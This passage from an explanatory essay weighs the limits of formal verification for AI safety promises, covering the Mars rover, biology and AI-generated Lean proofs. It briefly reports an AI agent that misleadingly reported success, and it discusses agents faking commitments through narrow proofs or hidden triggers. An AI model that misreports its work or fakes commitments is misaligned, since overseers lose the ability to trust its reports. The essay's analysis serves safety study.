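Critics of the recent proposals say that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof excluded errors in the design, but not a faulty transistor or a failed landing. Biology is harder still, because predicting the harm from a new virus would require a model of the whole human body, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, says the plan would require something "like a thousand years of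 progress in microbiology". It supports using AI to write verified software, but says this can't replace other work on AI safety.

Supporters reply that formal methods were rare because they took so much work, and that AI is now greatly reducing that work. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports them on that point. Philipp's agents proved tens of thousands of statements about security software with little human effort. Duclaux and colleagues produced about 159,000 lines of Lean in two months, and AI agents wrote most of them.

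Making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve the critics' main objection, though. Duclaux and colleagues still designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves, and in *SWE-Proof*, Claude's specifications often left out part of the required behaviour. In Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, the proof holds only relative to the model of the world, so it can't rule out a harm that the model leaves out.

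The critics are therefore right about promises such as "this system will never help anyone make a dangerous virus", at least with today's biology. Their objection is much weaker for a promise about what a program does with coins it controls, because the code largely determines the outcome. Bob's agent should demand proofs only for promises like the second and ask for other evidence about the rest.

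### Whether an AI agent has done this deliberately

None of the work on program games or AI-written proofs discussed so far documents an AI agent deliberately using a narrow proof to fake a commitment. Tennenholtz, Barasz and colleagues, Critch and colleagues, and Duclaux and colleagues analyse small programs designed as examples. The closest case is Philipp's agent, which misleadingly reported success, but nothing shows that it meant to deceive anyone. The omission at Tornado Cash was deliberate, but the attack involved no formal proof, and no account attributes it to an AI agent.

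This isn't good evidence that it has never happened, because a well-hidden trigger would be missing from the record too.
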